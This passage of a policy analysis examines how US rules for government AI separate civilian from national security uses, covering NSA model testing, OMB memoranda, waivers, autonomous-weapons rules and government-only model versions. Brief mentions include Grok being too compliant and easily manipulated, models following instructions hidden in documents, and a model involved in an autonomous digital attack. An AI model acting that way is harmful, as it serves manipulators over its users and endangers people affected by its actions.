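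The NSA also has an interest in the results. "We want access to all the models", Kosiba said. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The same ability to break into computers that makes a model dangerous to the public makes it useful to the NSA. Supporters can fairly say that an agency that runs a model on its own networks will test it well because it will want to find the model's faults. But that gives the NSA little reason to look for faults that would hurt only other people, such as bad medical advice.

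Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA director designates "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). One defence of this secrecy is that a published benchmark would help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. This is a better reason for keeping the benchmark secret than for preventing companies from contesting a designation, because a cleared reviewer outside the NSA could hear their challenges in private.

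Most of the reasons for letting national security agencies regulate their own AI do not apply to testing commercial models. Generals do not command a company's engineers or customers, and experience of intelligence missions is little help in judging a chatbot that tutors children. The need for speed even counts against the NSA's role, because testing before release can delay a product. VandeHei reports that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Someone could consistently let the armed forces write the rules for their own AI while wanting the Commerce Department to lead the testing of commercial models, or give that lead to the NSA because of its hackers while wanting OMB or Congress to set the rules for the Defense Department's own AI.

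Trump has moved towards giving the intelligence agencies a wider role than either claim requires. In October 2026 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's work on models almost certainly influenced the choice. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and skill at codebreaking is a weak qualification for that work.

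## The case for common minimum requirements

Advocates of common minimum requirements want certain safety rules to bind both civilian and national security uses of AI, though agencies could add stricter ones. Their arguments are mostly about the AI that agencies themselves use, and less about who should test a new chatbot before its public release. They disagree about how far a national security agency may depart from the civilian rules and who must be told when it does.

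### A strict version and an adjusted one

While the Biden administration was drafting its rules for government AI, two participants in a Senate forum on AI argued for a strict version of common minimum requirements in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. They wanted national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies to meet "the same baseline standards" as the rest of the federal government. Any modification for an agency would have to be narrow, public and strictly justified by a specific security need.

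The proposed baseline is fairly ordinary. An agency would assess an AI system's likely effects, get an independent evaluation, test the system in real conditions, reduce harms such as discrimination, train its staff, consult people with a stake in the system, and offer recourse to those it harmed. Most of this can be done in secret, since evaluators can hold clearances and analysts can train on a classified system. Consultation and recourse are much harder to do in secret, so an agency would probably seek most of its modifications to those two requirements.

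Civil liberties groups have made related demands. The *Response to Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, recommended that OMB replace the wholesale exemption of national security systems with "comparable" protections, testing and oversight. A day later, the Center's national security director went further in *AI Insight Forum* (Patel, 2023), urging Congress to apply the civilian framework itself to intelligence agencies and national security systems. EPIC has a more basic complaint, that Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's 2024 framework for national security AI without an equivalent replacement. An agency could meet that complaint by adopting good rules of its own, even if they differed from the civilian rules.

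Under the adjusted version, civilian standards are the default and national security bodies may adapt them for stated reasons. Trump adopted much of this for computer security in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It makes NIST's security standards the minimum for national security systems unless CNSS adapts them or "provides otherwise", but CNSS does not have to give reasons or keep the same level of protection.

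NSPM-11 takes a similar but weaker approach to AI. Section 3(c) calls for consistency with the civilian AI rules only "to the extent appropriate", and the memorandum sets no default. OMB's AI rules are only a model for the policy that CNSS and OMB must write, which was due by 3 September 2026 and must include reporting requirements.

Suppose an agency runs a classified system that compares travellers' faces with a watch list, and a civilian rule requires agencies to list their AI systems publicly. Under the strict version, the agency would publish the system's existence, purpose and rules for use. It would also disclose that it was withholding the score required for a match, and explain why. Under the adjusted version, CNSS could replace the public list with one that only cleared inspectors see, and give its reasons in a classified document. Inspectors might learn the same things under either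 version, but travellers would learn less under the adjusted one.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

Advocates of common minimum requirements think it odd to exempt national security uses of AI, where mistakes may do the most harm. An agency that wrongly refuses someone a benefit can pay it later, but nobody can give back a month in detention or reverse an air strike.

The best evidence offered for common minimum requirements concerns the FBI's face recognition programme, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited several times. As Patel recounts, GAO's 2016 report distinguished the detection rate, which is how often a system finds someone who is in its database, from the false positive rate, which is how often it matches someone who is not. The FBI had tested the detection rate in only one scenario. It had not tested the false positive rate at all, reasoning that its system produced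 leads rather than identifications and so could not produce a false identification. A single search could return up to 50 candidates. GAO later found that the FBI did not track which outside face recognition systems its staff used, and that almost none of the agents using one such system, Clearview AI, had been trained in it.

Some invented numbers show why the missing test matters. Imagine that a border system screens a million travellers, ten of whom are on a watch list. It detects 99% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

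- correct flags: 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10
- false flags: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

About 99 of every 100 people the system flags are innocent. An agency that measured only the detection rate would report that the system was 99% successful.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a second example. Patel cites a 2017 audit in which its inspector general found that DHS had not measured whether its pilot programmes for screening people's social media worked. A year earlier, a DHS brief had concluded that screening refugees' social media revealed no clear links to security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as possible threats.

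This evidence shows that agencies with a security mission have skipped basic tests, and that outside auditors and inspectors general then exposed the omissions. It does not show that classified AI makes more mistakes than civilian AI. The six wrongful arrests mentioned in Just Security came from police use of face recognition, and the FBI used its system for ordinary criminal cases as well as intelligence.

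Secrecy makes such gaps harder to find. A traveller pulled aside on every trip cannot tell whether an algorithm is responsible. Patel calls the existing redress options at DHS and the FBI "very weak". Guariglia (2026), testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that government secrecy keeps both lawmakers and the public from knowing when generative AI makes mistakes.

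Appeals can also reveal errors in a system. If a benefits office's software misreads a certain kind of medical form, claimants will complain and somebody may notice the pattern. A secret watch-list system gets hardly any such feedback. Defenders of separate rules are right that an intelligence agency often cannot offer notice and appeal, but the agency should have to make up for the lost feedback with more testing before it uses the system.

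### One model on both sides

The 1988 exemptions covered specialised machines, many built for a single mission. Today civilian and national security agencies often buy the same product. On 31 August 2026 the Department of Defense added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its GenAI.mil site (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). News followed ten days later that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the civilian government, had arranged for agencies to have ChatGPT until 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). If a shared model tends to invent sources or follow instructions hidden in a document, both groups of users are exposed to the fault.

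The government has already had to deal with a fault that concerns both civilian and military users, in xAI's Grok. A GSA team studying AI reported that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra safeguards it was too willing to do what users asked, according to a news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* adds that GSA officials thought the model was susceptible to manipulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the NSA had also raised concerns. The Pentagon still agreed to use Grok in classified systems, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports. It may have had good answers to the warnings, but a common rule could have required it to write them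 down before going ahead.

The fact that agencies share models is a stronger argument for common tests of those models than for common rules on systems and uses. GSA's phrase "unguarded configurations" matters because the Defense Department could add filters to Grok that a civilian agency lacks, or remove some that a civilian agency keeps. Both agencies can use a finding about the model to decide what to look for, but each still has to check the system it has built.

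Reuse causes the same difficulty inside a single department. DHS now instructs its components to share their AI models and code. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the possible gain in openness but warned that a component may adopt a model that was reviewed for a different mission. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered similar sharing across the national security agencies, through exchanges for AI models and data.

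The civilian and national security copies of a model may also come to differ. Under NSPM-11, agencies must make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Nguyen and Horowitz essays trace this requirement to the department's fight with Anthropic, and commanders clearly have reason to want a tool that does not change suddenly. But a developer that fixes a dangerous fault may be able to update a civilian customer's copy immediately while having to wait for approval to update the military's. A common minimum could set a deadline for the government to approve or reject safety fixes.

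Common rules could come from outside the government. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argues that national security officials should engage with civil AI regulation even though the broadest regimes exempt military uses. An army that buys commercial models gets products designed for civilian markets and civilian law.

### Agencies as judges of their own systems

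An official who wants a system in service has a reason to interpret its test results favorably. Safety assurance therefore needs someone with the authority to reject the evidence, who could in principle work for the same agency. But Patel says that operational concerns have easily overridden the DHS staff who review new tools for privacy, civil rights and legality, and that those staff lack the means to evaluate AI rigorously. Matthew Johnson, the Defense Department's chief of responsible AI, resigned in early 2026 partly because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought, according to the story in the AI Incident Database.

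In the autumn, a new DHS directive on AI kept a ban on improper large-scale surveillance but let the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told Wilkinson. He objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects any competent chief AI officer to be able to explain away a conflict. When Wilkinson asked about a $125 million contract that would enable Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, to monitor a million people, ICE answered that its own information office would assess whether any AI the contractor used complied with the directive.

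The White House has set stricter conditions for waivers elsewhere. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but allowed exceptions of up to a year. The head of the agency must personally report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An agency that wants to keep such a supplier therefore faces more scrutiny than a DHS official who wants to lift a ban on surveillance.

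These examples also weaken the strict version, because most of DHS is civilian. When OMB issued its first full set of civilian AI rules, the Brennan Center (2024) pointed out that agencies could waive the minimum practices without external review, although they had to report waivers to OMB and generally disclose them. A guest on Federal News Network noted that agencies could also avoid the rules by defining a system as outside their scope. Applying such rules to the NSA would give it the same loopholes. The argument against letting agencies judge themselves therefore supports an outside check on both civilian and national security agencies, whether from OMB, Congress or the kind of independent testing authority proposed in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

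### Secrecy, double work and a low minimum

Disclosure is the most serious problem for the strict version, since even a short public notice can help an adversary. The Brennan Center anticipated this objection and proposed that agencies normally publish a system's existence, capabilities, purpose and governing rules, none of which would identify a person or an investigation. By the end of 2020, fourteen local governments already required annual reports on police surveillance technology. The Center also thought an agency should not be able to withhold what the press or congressional testimony had already revealed.

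The argument for disclosure is convincing for face recognition at an airport, which everyone knows about. It is less convincing for foreign intelligence, where the existence of a tool may be secret. If the NSA announced a system for sorting messages from one obscure radio network, the network's owners would stop using that network. A strict disclosure rule needs a fallback for such cases. Under the one in the Brennan Center's comments, the agency would justify each omission to OMB in detail, and OMB would publish the number of exemptions by agency every year without revealing what they covered.

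Opponents can also object that agencies would have to comply twice, once with the civilian minimum and again with their own rules. Congress had the same concern about some computers in 1987. Approval is already slow. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Defense Department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only after months of security testing. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, earlier that August, OpenAI's newest models had become available to the government through a version of ChatGPT authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services.

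How much the two reviews overlapped is unclear, but separate oversight did not prevent the duplicate work and may have caused some of it. With a common minimum, one body could test the model once and each agency could test only what it added. That would save time only if agencies accepted each other's results, as NIST agreed to do with the NSA's product ratings in 1989. Some extra work would remain, because somebody has to document every departure from the minimum, and the Defense Department has many systems.

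The adjusted version is more open to the objection that its minimum could fall too low to mean much. CNSS can adapt a civilian standard until little of it remains, and defence and intelligence officials hold three of its four votes. The civilian rules may be weakening as well. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably do not count as high-impact. FedRAMP is no substitute, because it examines the security of a cloud service rather than a model's behaviour. Kelley notes that OpenAI's models went live weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack.

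Even a low minimum would be useful. The FBI would have failed to meet a modest rule requiring agencies to measure false positives before relying on face recognition. A public minimum is also easier to defend than a secret one. Lawyers could attack the DHS waiver within weeks because they could read the directive. This reply depends on people outside CNSS being able to see what it has changed, which NSPM-12 does not guarantee. The adjusted version would be much stronger if CNSS had to record its reasons and show them to a cleared reviewer from outside the national security agencies.

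### The questions in dispute

Supporters and opponents of common requirements weigh secrecy and speed differently, and evidence may never bring them together on that. They also disagree about facts:

- Which AI deployments do the civilian rules leave out? A common minimum would change little if the exemption covered only weapons and intercepted messages. The Brennan Center thinks it reaches large FBI and DHS systems that affect people inside the United States.
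- Are national security standards weaker than civilian ones? Defenders of separate rules expect specialists to be at least as demanding. Their critics expect rules that nobody outside can read to be looser.
- When one side discovers a fault in a shared model, does the other side hear about it and act? The warnings about Grok reached senior officials, but that does not establish what the Defense Department did with them.
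- Who is best able to test frontier models? The NSA's skill at hacking counts for a lot if cyberattacks are the main danger, and for less if the dangers are broader.
- Can anyone outside a national security agency find out that its AI is unsafe and make it stop? If commanders, inspectors general and congressional committees already do this reliably, the case for a common minimum loses much of its force.

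## Which AI deployments fall outside the common requirements

The main civilian rules for the government's own use of AI are in M-25-21, OMB's April 2025 memorandum. They do not apply to AI in national security systems. That exemption covers much more than weapons and intercepted messages, because a system can qualify if it always operates under the rules for classified information. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the most important civilian requirements on their ordinary, unclassified systems. The Defense Department has no such additional exemption, so its payroll and hiring systems have to meet most of the same requirements as those of any other department.

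### The statutory test

The current test comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section starts with any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on its behalf. The system is a national security system if it meets at least one of six conditions. Five of them concern its function, operation or use:

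- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic activities, such as making or breaking codes, related to national security.
- It involves the command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission.

The remaining condition applies regardless of what the system does. A system qualifies if its operators protect it at all times under the procedures for information that an executive order or an act of Congress keeps classified for reasons of national defence or foreign policy.

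Congress excluded "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, from the condition about critical missions. Without this exclusion, the Defense Department could have called its payroll system critical to every mission, because an army needs to pay its soldiers to keep fighting. The exclusion applies only to that condition, so a payroll system for undercover officers that ran entirely on a classified network would still be a national security system.

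The phrase "at all times" in the definition excludes a network that carries classified material only occasionally, unless it qualifies on another ground. But the word "involves" sets no minimum for how much of a system's use must be intelligence work. Suppose immigration officials use a database mainly to schedule interviews, and intelligence analysts search it a few times a week. On a literal reading, its use involves intelligence activities, so the whole database qualifies. The definition does not limit itself to systems built for intelligence work, though a stricter reader could argue that Congress meant it to.

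None of the conditions that define a national security system concerns how much harm the system could do. A classified program that only reformats documents meets the definition, while an unclassified one that could wrongly cut off a disabled veteran's income does not. Since 2024, OMB has used this test to decide which AI needs which safeguards. It is poorly suited to that purpose, though it is reasonable for deciding who protects the government's information.

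The agency responsible for a system decides whether it qualifies. When OMB drafted its first AI rules in 2023, it received 208 written submissions. Some commenters warned that an agency could use a trivial national security purpose to exempt AI for policing or immigration. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) answered that an agency should not designate a system "lightly". OMB argued that the law limits the grounds for designation and that designated systems have to meet stringent cybersecurity controls.

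The extra controls probably deter some agencies from using the label frivolously. The two policies OMB cited for them are no longer in effect, but in NSPM-12 the White House set security requirements that equal or exceed a set of civilian ones. However, the controls do not deter an agency that keeps a system on a classified network, because it already has them in place. They also guard mainly against intruders, while the commenters were worried about what the agency itself might do.

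Some commenters asked about systems with both national security and ordinary functions, and about systems that civilian and intelligence agencies share. OMB left the exemption unchanged and gave no separate rule for either kind. M-25-21 does not require agencies to disclose which systems they exclude on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot check how often agencies apply the definition too broadly. The Brennan Center's fear that the exemption covers large FBI and DHS systems is plausible given the legal text, but nobody can confirm it from the records that M-25-21 makes public.

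### How OMB's rules treat military and intelligence agencies

In March 2024, OMB issued its first full set of AI rules, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024). The rules exclude AI used "as a component of a National Security System". OMB said it had to exclude these systems because Biden's 2023 executive order on AI reserved them for a separate presidential memorandum.

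In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required the exclusion. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) replaced M-24-10 that April but still kept the exclusion in the same words. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI has a similar exemption, according to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, by the law firm Hunton.

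OMB's requirements apply only to the part of a system that relies on AI, but the exemption covers any AI that is a component of a national security system, whatever that component does. If an agency adds a chatbot for questions about annual leave to a classified intelligence platform, the chatbot is exempt.

Outside national security systems, M-25-21 requires the Defense Department, like civilian departments, to meet the minimum requirements for high-impact AI and publish an AI strategy. But the strategy does not have to describe the department's main current and planned uses of AI, and the department does not have to list individual uses in a public inventory. Congress had already exempted the department from the inventory in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022.

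Intelligence agencies have a much broader exemption. Vought encouraged them to follow the high-impact requirements but did not require it, even for unclassified systems with no secret purpose. If an intelligence agency and the Department of Agriculture both used the same software to reject job applicants, Agriculture would have to test it first, assess its effects and, when appropriate, let applicants appeal. OMB's rules would not require the intelligence agency to do any of this. Neither secrecy nor mission can justify an exemption this broad, because rejecting a job applicant on an unclassified system need not reveal anything about spying. The exemption is again partly a result of the 2022 act, which places no requirements on intelligence agencies.

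The definition of "agency" leaves another gap because it omits government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including laboratories that do national defence research. M-25-21 still covers AI developed or used on an agency's behalf, so a laboratory's work for a department may still be covered. M-25-21 does not explain where a laboratory's own use of AI ends and its work for the department begins.

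### Waivers and other ways out

Even on a civilian system, most of the minimum requirements apply only to high-impact AI. OMB counts a use as high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on such things as rights, safety or access to government services. Vought listed fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits, identifying criminal suspects and assessing foreigners who want to enter the country. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. OMB's definition applies with or without human oversight, so a use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

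Agencies can also run a pilot without meeting the minimum requirements. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, and the people affected should be able to opt out when possible. Vought set no maximum number of people or months. A six-week pilot in one benefits office clearly qualifies, and a year-long pilot in several states might too.

If neither route is available, the chief AI officer may waive one or more requirements for a specific application. The officer has to make a written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would do one of two things: increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must then:

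- report the waiver, its justification and the supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days;
- certify every year that the waiver is still valid;
- reassess it if conditions change significantly.

As far as law and government policy allow, the agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. If it has no waivers or findings of this kind, it must say so publicly.

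These rules are close to the ones in M-24-10, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that OMB retained the waiver process. In 2023 some commenters had asked OMB to set time limits on waivers or abolish them. OMB instead required annual certification and public summaries, so an agency can keep a waiver indefinitely by certifying it again each year. OMB does not have to approve the waiver. The officer who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which is an awkward combination. Still, a waiver under M-25-21 normally leaves a public record, which does not happen when an agency treats the system as a national security system.

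### The 2024 framework and its withdrawal

For about nineteen months, a separate framework covered AI in national security systems. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) sets out its aim of harnessing AI for national security while protecting human rights, privacy and safety. The office's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published the same day, contained the detailed rules. Under these rules, either OMB's requirements or the framework would govern every federal use of AI.

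The framework prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum requirements for others. It also partly addressed the complaint about policing and immigration. If OMB had listed a use as affecting rights or safety, the framework classified it as high-impact inside a national security system too, provided it took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned entry to the country. An agency could therefore no longer avoid all AI safeguards by moving an immigration tool onto a classified network.

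In one respect its waivers were stricter than OMB's. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, and had to report the waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other departments concerned were to publish the total number of waivers and the number still active every year. The public would have been able to see a sudden rise in waivers, but not what they were for.

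Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 says the Biden memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but officials wrote it to carry out a section of NSM-25, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance.

The rescission took effect immediately, but CNSS and OMB had 90 days to write a replacement, so the White House accepted a gap from the start. The policy and a classified annex on sensitive national security issues were due on 3 September 2026. Neither appears to be public as of early December, and it is unclear whether CNSS and OMB have issued the policy. The annex would not be public even if it had been issued, because it would be classified. Much of the policy could be unclassified, but Trump's order to issue it did not require the two bodies to publish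 it.

Even if no policy exists yet, the Constitution, privacy law and cybersecurity requirements apply to AI in national security systems, as do NSPM-11's general policies on reliable and lawful AI. EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect the rights it mentions. Agencies also have their own older policies, including the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI and the intelligence community's principles for AI ethics. Both OMB memoranda refer to these two documents, which predate NSM-25 and so probably survived its rescission. Trump told agencies to revise such policies after the new guidance is issued, so they have little reason to revise them sooner.

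There is no longer any assurance that every federal use of AI falls under a specific set of rules with a known waiver process. CNSS and OMB could restore that assurance with a strong policy, but unless they publish at least its scope and waiver rules, nobody outside the government will know whether they have.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons have had their own rules since 2012. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and to some weapons with less autonomy. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the first major update in January 2023. The updated directive still excluded autonomous tools for cyber operations.

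The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that these reviews do not cover early scientific work, prototypes and experiments. The deputy secretary can waive either review, or both, for "urgent military need". Congress has since added a section on these waivers, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, to the defence act for 2026. Notifying Congress informs people outside the department of a waiver but does not make it public.

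In NSPM-11, Trump ordered another update to the directive by 3 September 2026 and annual reviews after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, warning that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce the danger if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the human judgement that commanders and operators exercise over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to the argument over AI in bombing.

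The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite. According to the article, people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, which can lead to "dangerous oversights". The definitions also determine which weapons need a senior review.

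As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department does not appear to have published a new version. The 2023 text so far seems to remain in force, although the department could have issued a revision without releasing it. In June, a Senate committee approved its own rules for military AI and autonomous weapons as part of the 2027 defence bill. If Congress enacts such rules, Hegseth will not be able to remove them by revising a directive.

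### One model in four uses

Suppose four parts of the government license the same language model. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to recommend whether to grant disability benefits. The Defense Department uses it to find payroll errors, the State Department uses it to analyze reports on a classified network, and a military headquarters uses it to suggest targets. The NSA might designate the model a covered frontier model because of its hacking ability, but the designation would not determine which of these rules apply to its use.

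| Use | National security system? | Main AI rules | Who can waive them | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' benefits | No | M-25-21, including its high-impact requirements | The department's chief AI officer | An inventory entry, an AI strategy, a compliance plan and summaries of any waivers |
| Defense Department payroll | No | M-25-21, including the high-impact requirements if the AI largely determines someone's pay | The department's chief AI officer | An AI strategy, which can leave out individual uses, a compliance plan and summaries of any waivers |
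| Analysis on a classified State Department network | Yes | NSPM-11 and any CNSS-OMB policy | Unclear | Nothing under NSPM-11 |
| Targeting support | Yes | NSPM-11, any CNSS-OMB policy, and Directive 3000.09 if the AI is part of a weapon it covers | The deputy secretary of defense for the directive's reviews; otherwise unclear | Nothing under NSPM-11 |

The benefits system is the simplest case. M-25-21 presumes that AI for deciding eligibility is high-impact, so the department has to test the system and assess its effects before using it, then monitor it and, when appropriate, offer claimants a human review and an appeal. If the department argued that the model only summarises medical records for an official who makes the decision, it would have to record that argument and publish a summary, and a veterans' group could then dispute it.

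The payroll system is a civilian system because it does routine business, even though the armed forces depend on it. Suppose the model identifies overpayments and the department deducts them from employees' wages. M-25-21 presumes that AI for determining pay is high-impact, so employees should get much the same protection as veterans. But the public may well not know about the system, because the Defense Department does not have to list it.

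Hegseth's monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, but that power presumably covers only the department's own requirements. It would therefore not extend to OMB's requirements in the payroll case, even though those are in a memorandum rather than a statute. M-25-21 allows only the chief AI officer to waive them, and a defence secretary's strategy should not override OMB's rules for the whole government.

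The State Department's system is exempt because it runs on a classified network. The exemption makes little practical difference if an analyst asks the model to summarise newspaper reports about a foreign election. No decision with a significant effect rests mainly on the summary, so this use would probably not be high-impact even on an unclassified system. The exemption matters much more if officials use the model to recommend which visa applicants to refuse. M-25-21 would presume that use to be high-impact on an unclassified system, and the 2024 framework would have treated it as high-impact on the classified one. Since June, the only published AI rules for that use on the classified system have been the general policies in NSPM-11.

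The State Department's chief AI officer could have waived the framework's requirements for a year at a time. No public document now identifies who can exempt the department from whatever requirements have replaced them. The exceptions NSPM-11 allows concern supplier contracts, not the safety of a particular system.

The targeting system meets several of the conditions for a national security system, since it involves the command of military forces and is critical to a military mission. M-25-21 lists attacks that could seriously injure people among its presumed high-impact uses, but the exemption for national security systems takes precedence. Directive 3000.09 may not apply either. If the model runs on a headquarters computer and ranks possible targets, and a separate crew decides whether to fire, it is probably a planning tool rather than part of an autonomous weapon.

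The framework had partly addressed this by prohibiting agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. By rescinding it, Trump removed the clearest public rule for AI that is used to advise on an attack but not to carry it out. The Defense Department may well have equivalent internal rules. But outsiders can see much less of any such rules than of those for the benefits system, even though a mistake with benefits may be reversible and a mistaken casualty estimate could contribute to someone's death.

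### Versions that only the government can use

The example assumes all four agencies use the same version of the model, but some developers make special versions for the government. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a group of models for US national security agencies that work with classified information. The company said these models refused less often when handling classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement did not include the test results.

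A lower refusal rate can be justified, because a cleared analyst has good reason to show a model secret documents and a model that kept declining to read them would be useless. But a published evaluation of the commercial version cannot establish how a version with different refusal behaviour will respond to a dangerous request, so an agency would need results for its own version.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, may not fill this gap. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and makes no exception for government customers, so it could cover a government-only version. But the law leaves unclear how much change counts as substantial, and training a model to accept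 classified documents may not be enough.

Even where SB 53 would otherwise cover a deployment, the law as enacted does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract that prohibited the developer from disclosing its test results would probably create such a conflict, but one with no terms on disclosure would not. The developer may also redact its reports to protect national security. A federal agency can therefore keep the safety evidence for its own version of a model secret by prohibiting disclosure in the contract.

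The government can also customise models itself. NSPM-11 allows agencies to use specially adapted or internally developed AI when a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. Agencies are to share these versions where possible, so one agency could adapt a model to translate intercepted calls and another could use it to rank suspects. The developer's published evaluation would not cover the adaptation or the second use.

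Contracts can impose safety limits as well as secrecy, including on systems that OMB's rules do not cover. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. It is fair to object that an unelected company should not decide how the armed forces use a product. But if "any lawful use" becomes the standard term, companies will no longer set such limits, and any further limits will have to come from the government.

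### What the AI inventories omit

The government's public inventories of AI cannot show how large the exempt group is. In December 2024 OMB released a combined inventory of more than 1,700 AI uses at 37 agencies, and the agencies had classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. The inventory left out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and all AI in national security systems, which together may well include the uses with the most serious consequences.

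For a time, M-24-10 should have reduced this gap. It required agencies, including the Defense Department, to publish aggregate figures for uses within its scope that they did not list individually. The figures were to cover how many of these uses affected rights or safety, and how far they complied with the minimum requirements. Vought left this requirement out of M-25-21. Secrecy is a weak reason for the change, because the department could have continued to publish the figures without naming any system.

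The 2024 framework also required agencies to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of high-impact AI in national security systems, including uses under a waiver. The public had no right to see this inventory. The requirement ended when Trump rescinded the framework. The replacement policy must include reporting requirements, which CNSS and OMB could use to restore the inventory.

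A count of uses would be a crude measure because it would give the same weight to a tool that one translator opens twice a month and a system that screens every traveller at an airport. To judge the scale of the exemption, Congress or an auditor would need to know how many high-impact uses it covers, roughly how many people they affect, and which statutory condition each agency relied on. Agencies could give most of this information as totals without revealing what any system does.

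## Whether the two sets of standards differ in strength

Exempting a system from the civilian rules makes it less safe only if the rules that replace them are weaker. In computer security they mostly aren't, because the standards for national security systems start from NIST's and usually add to them, especially in cryptography. In AI, the published national security requirements were about as demanding as the civilian ones until June 2026, and in places stricter. Since then they have been much less extensive.

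### One catalogue of security controls

Civilian and national security agencies choose their safeguards, called controls, from the same catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53. Examples include recording who used a system and checking a supplier's background. The catalogue groups the controls into 20 families, and no agency applies every control to every system.

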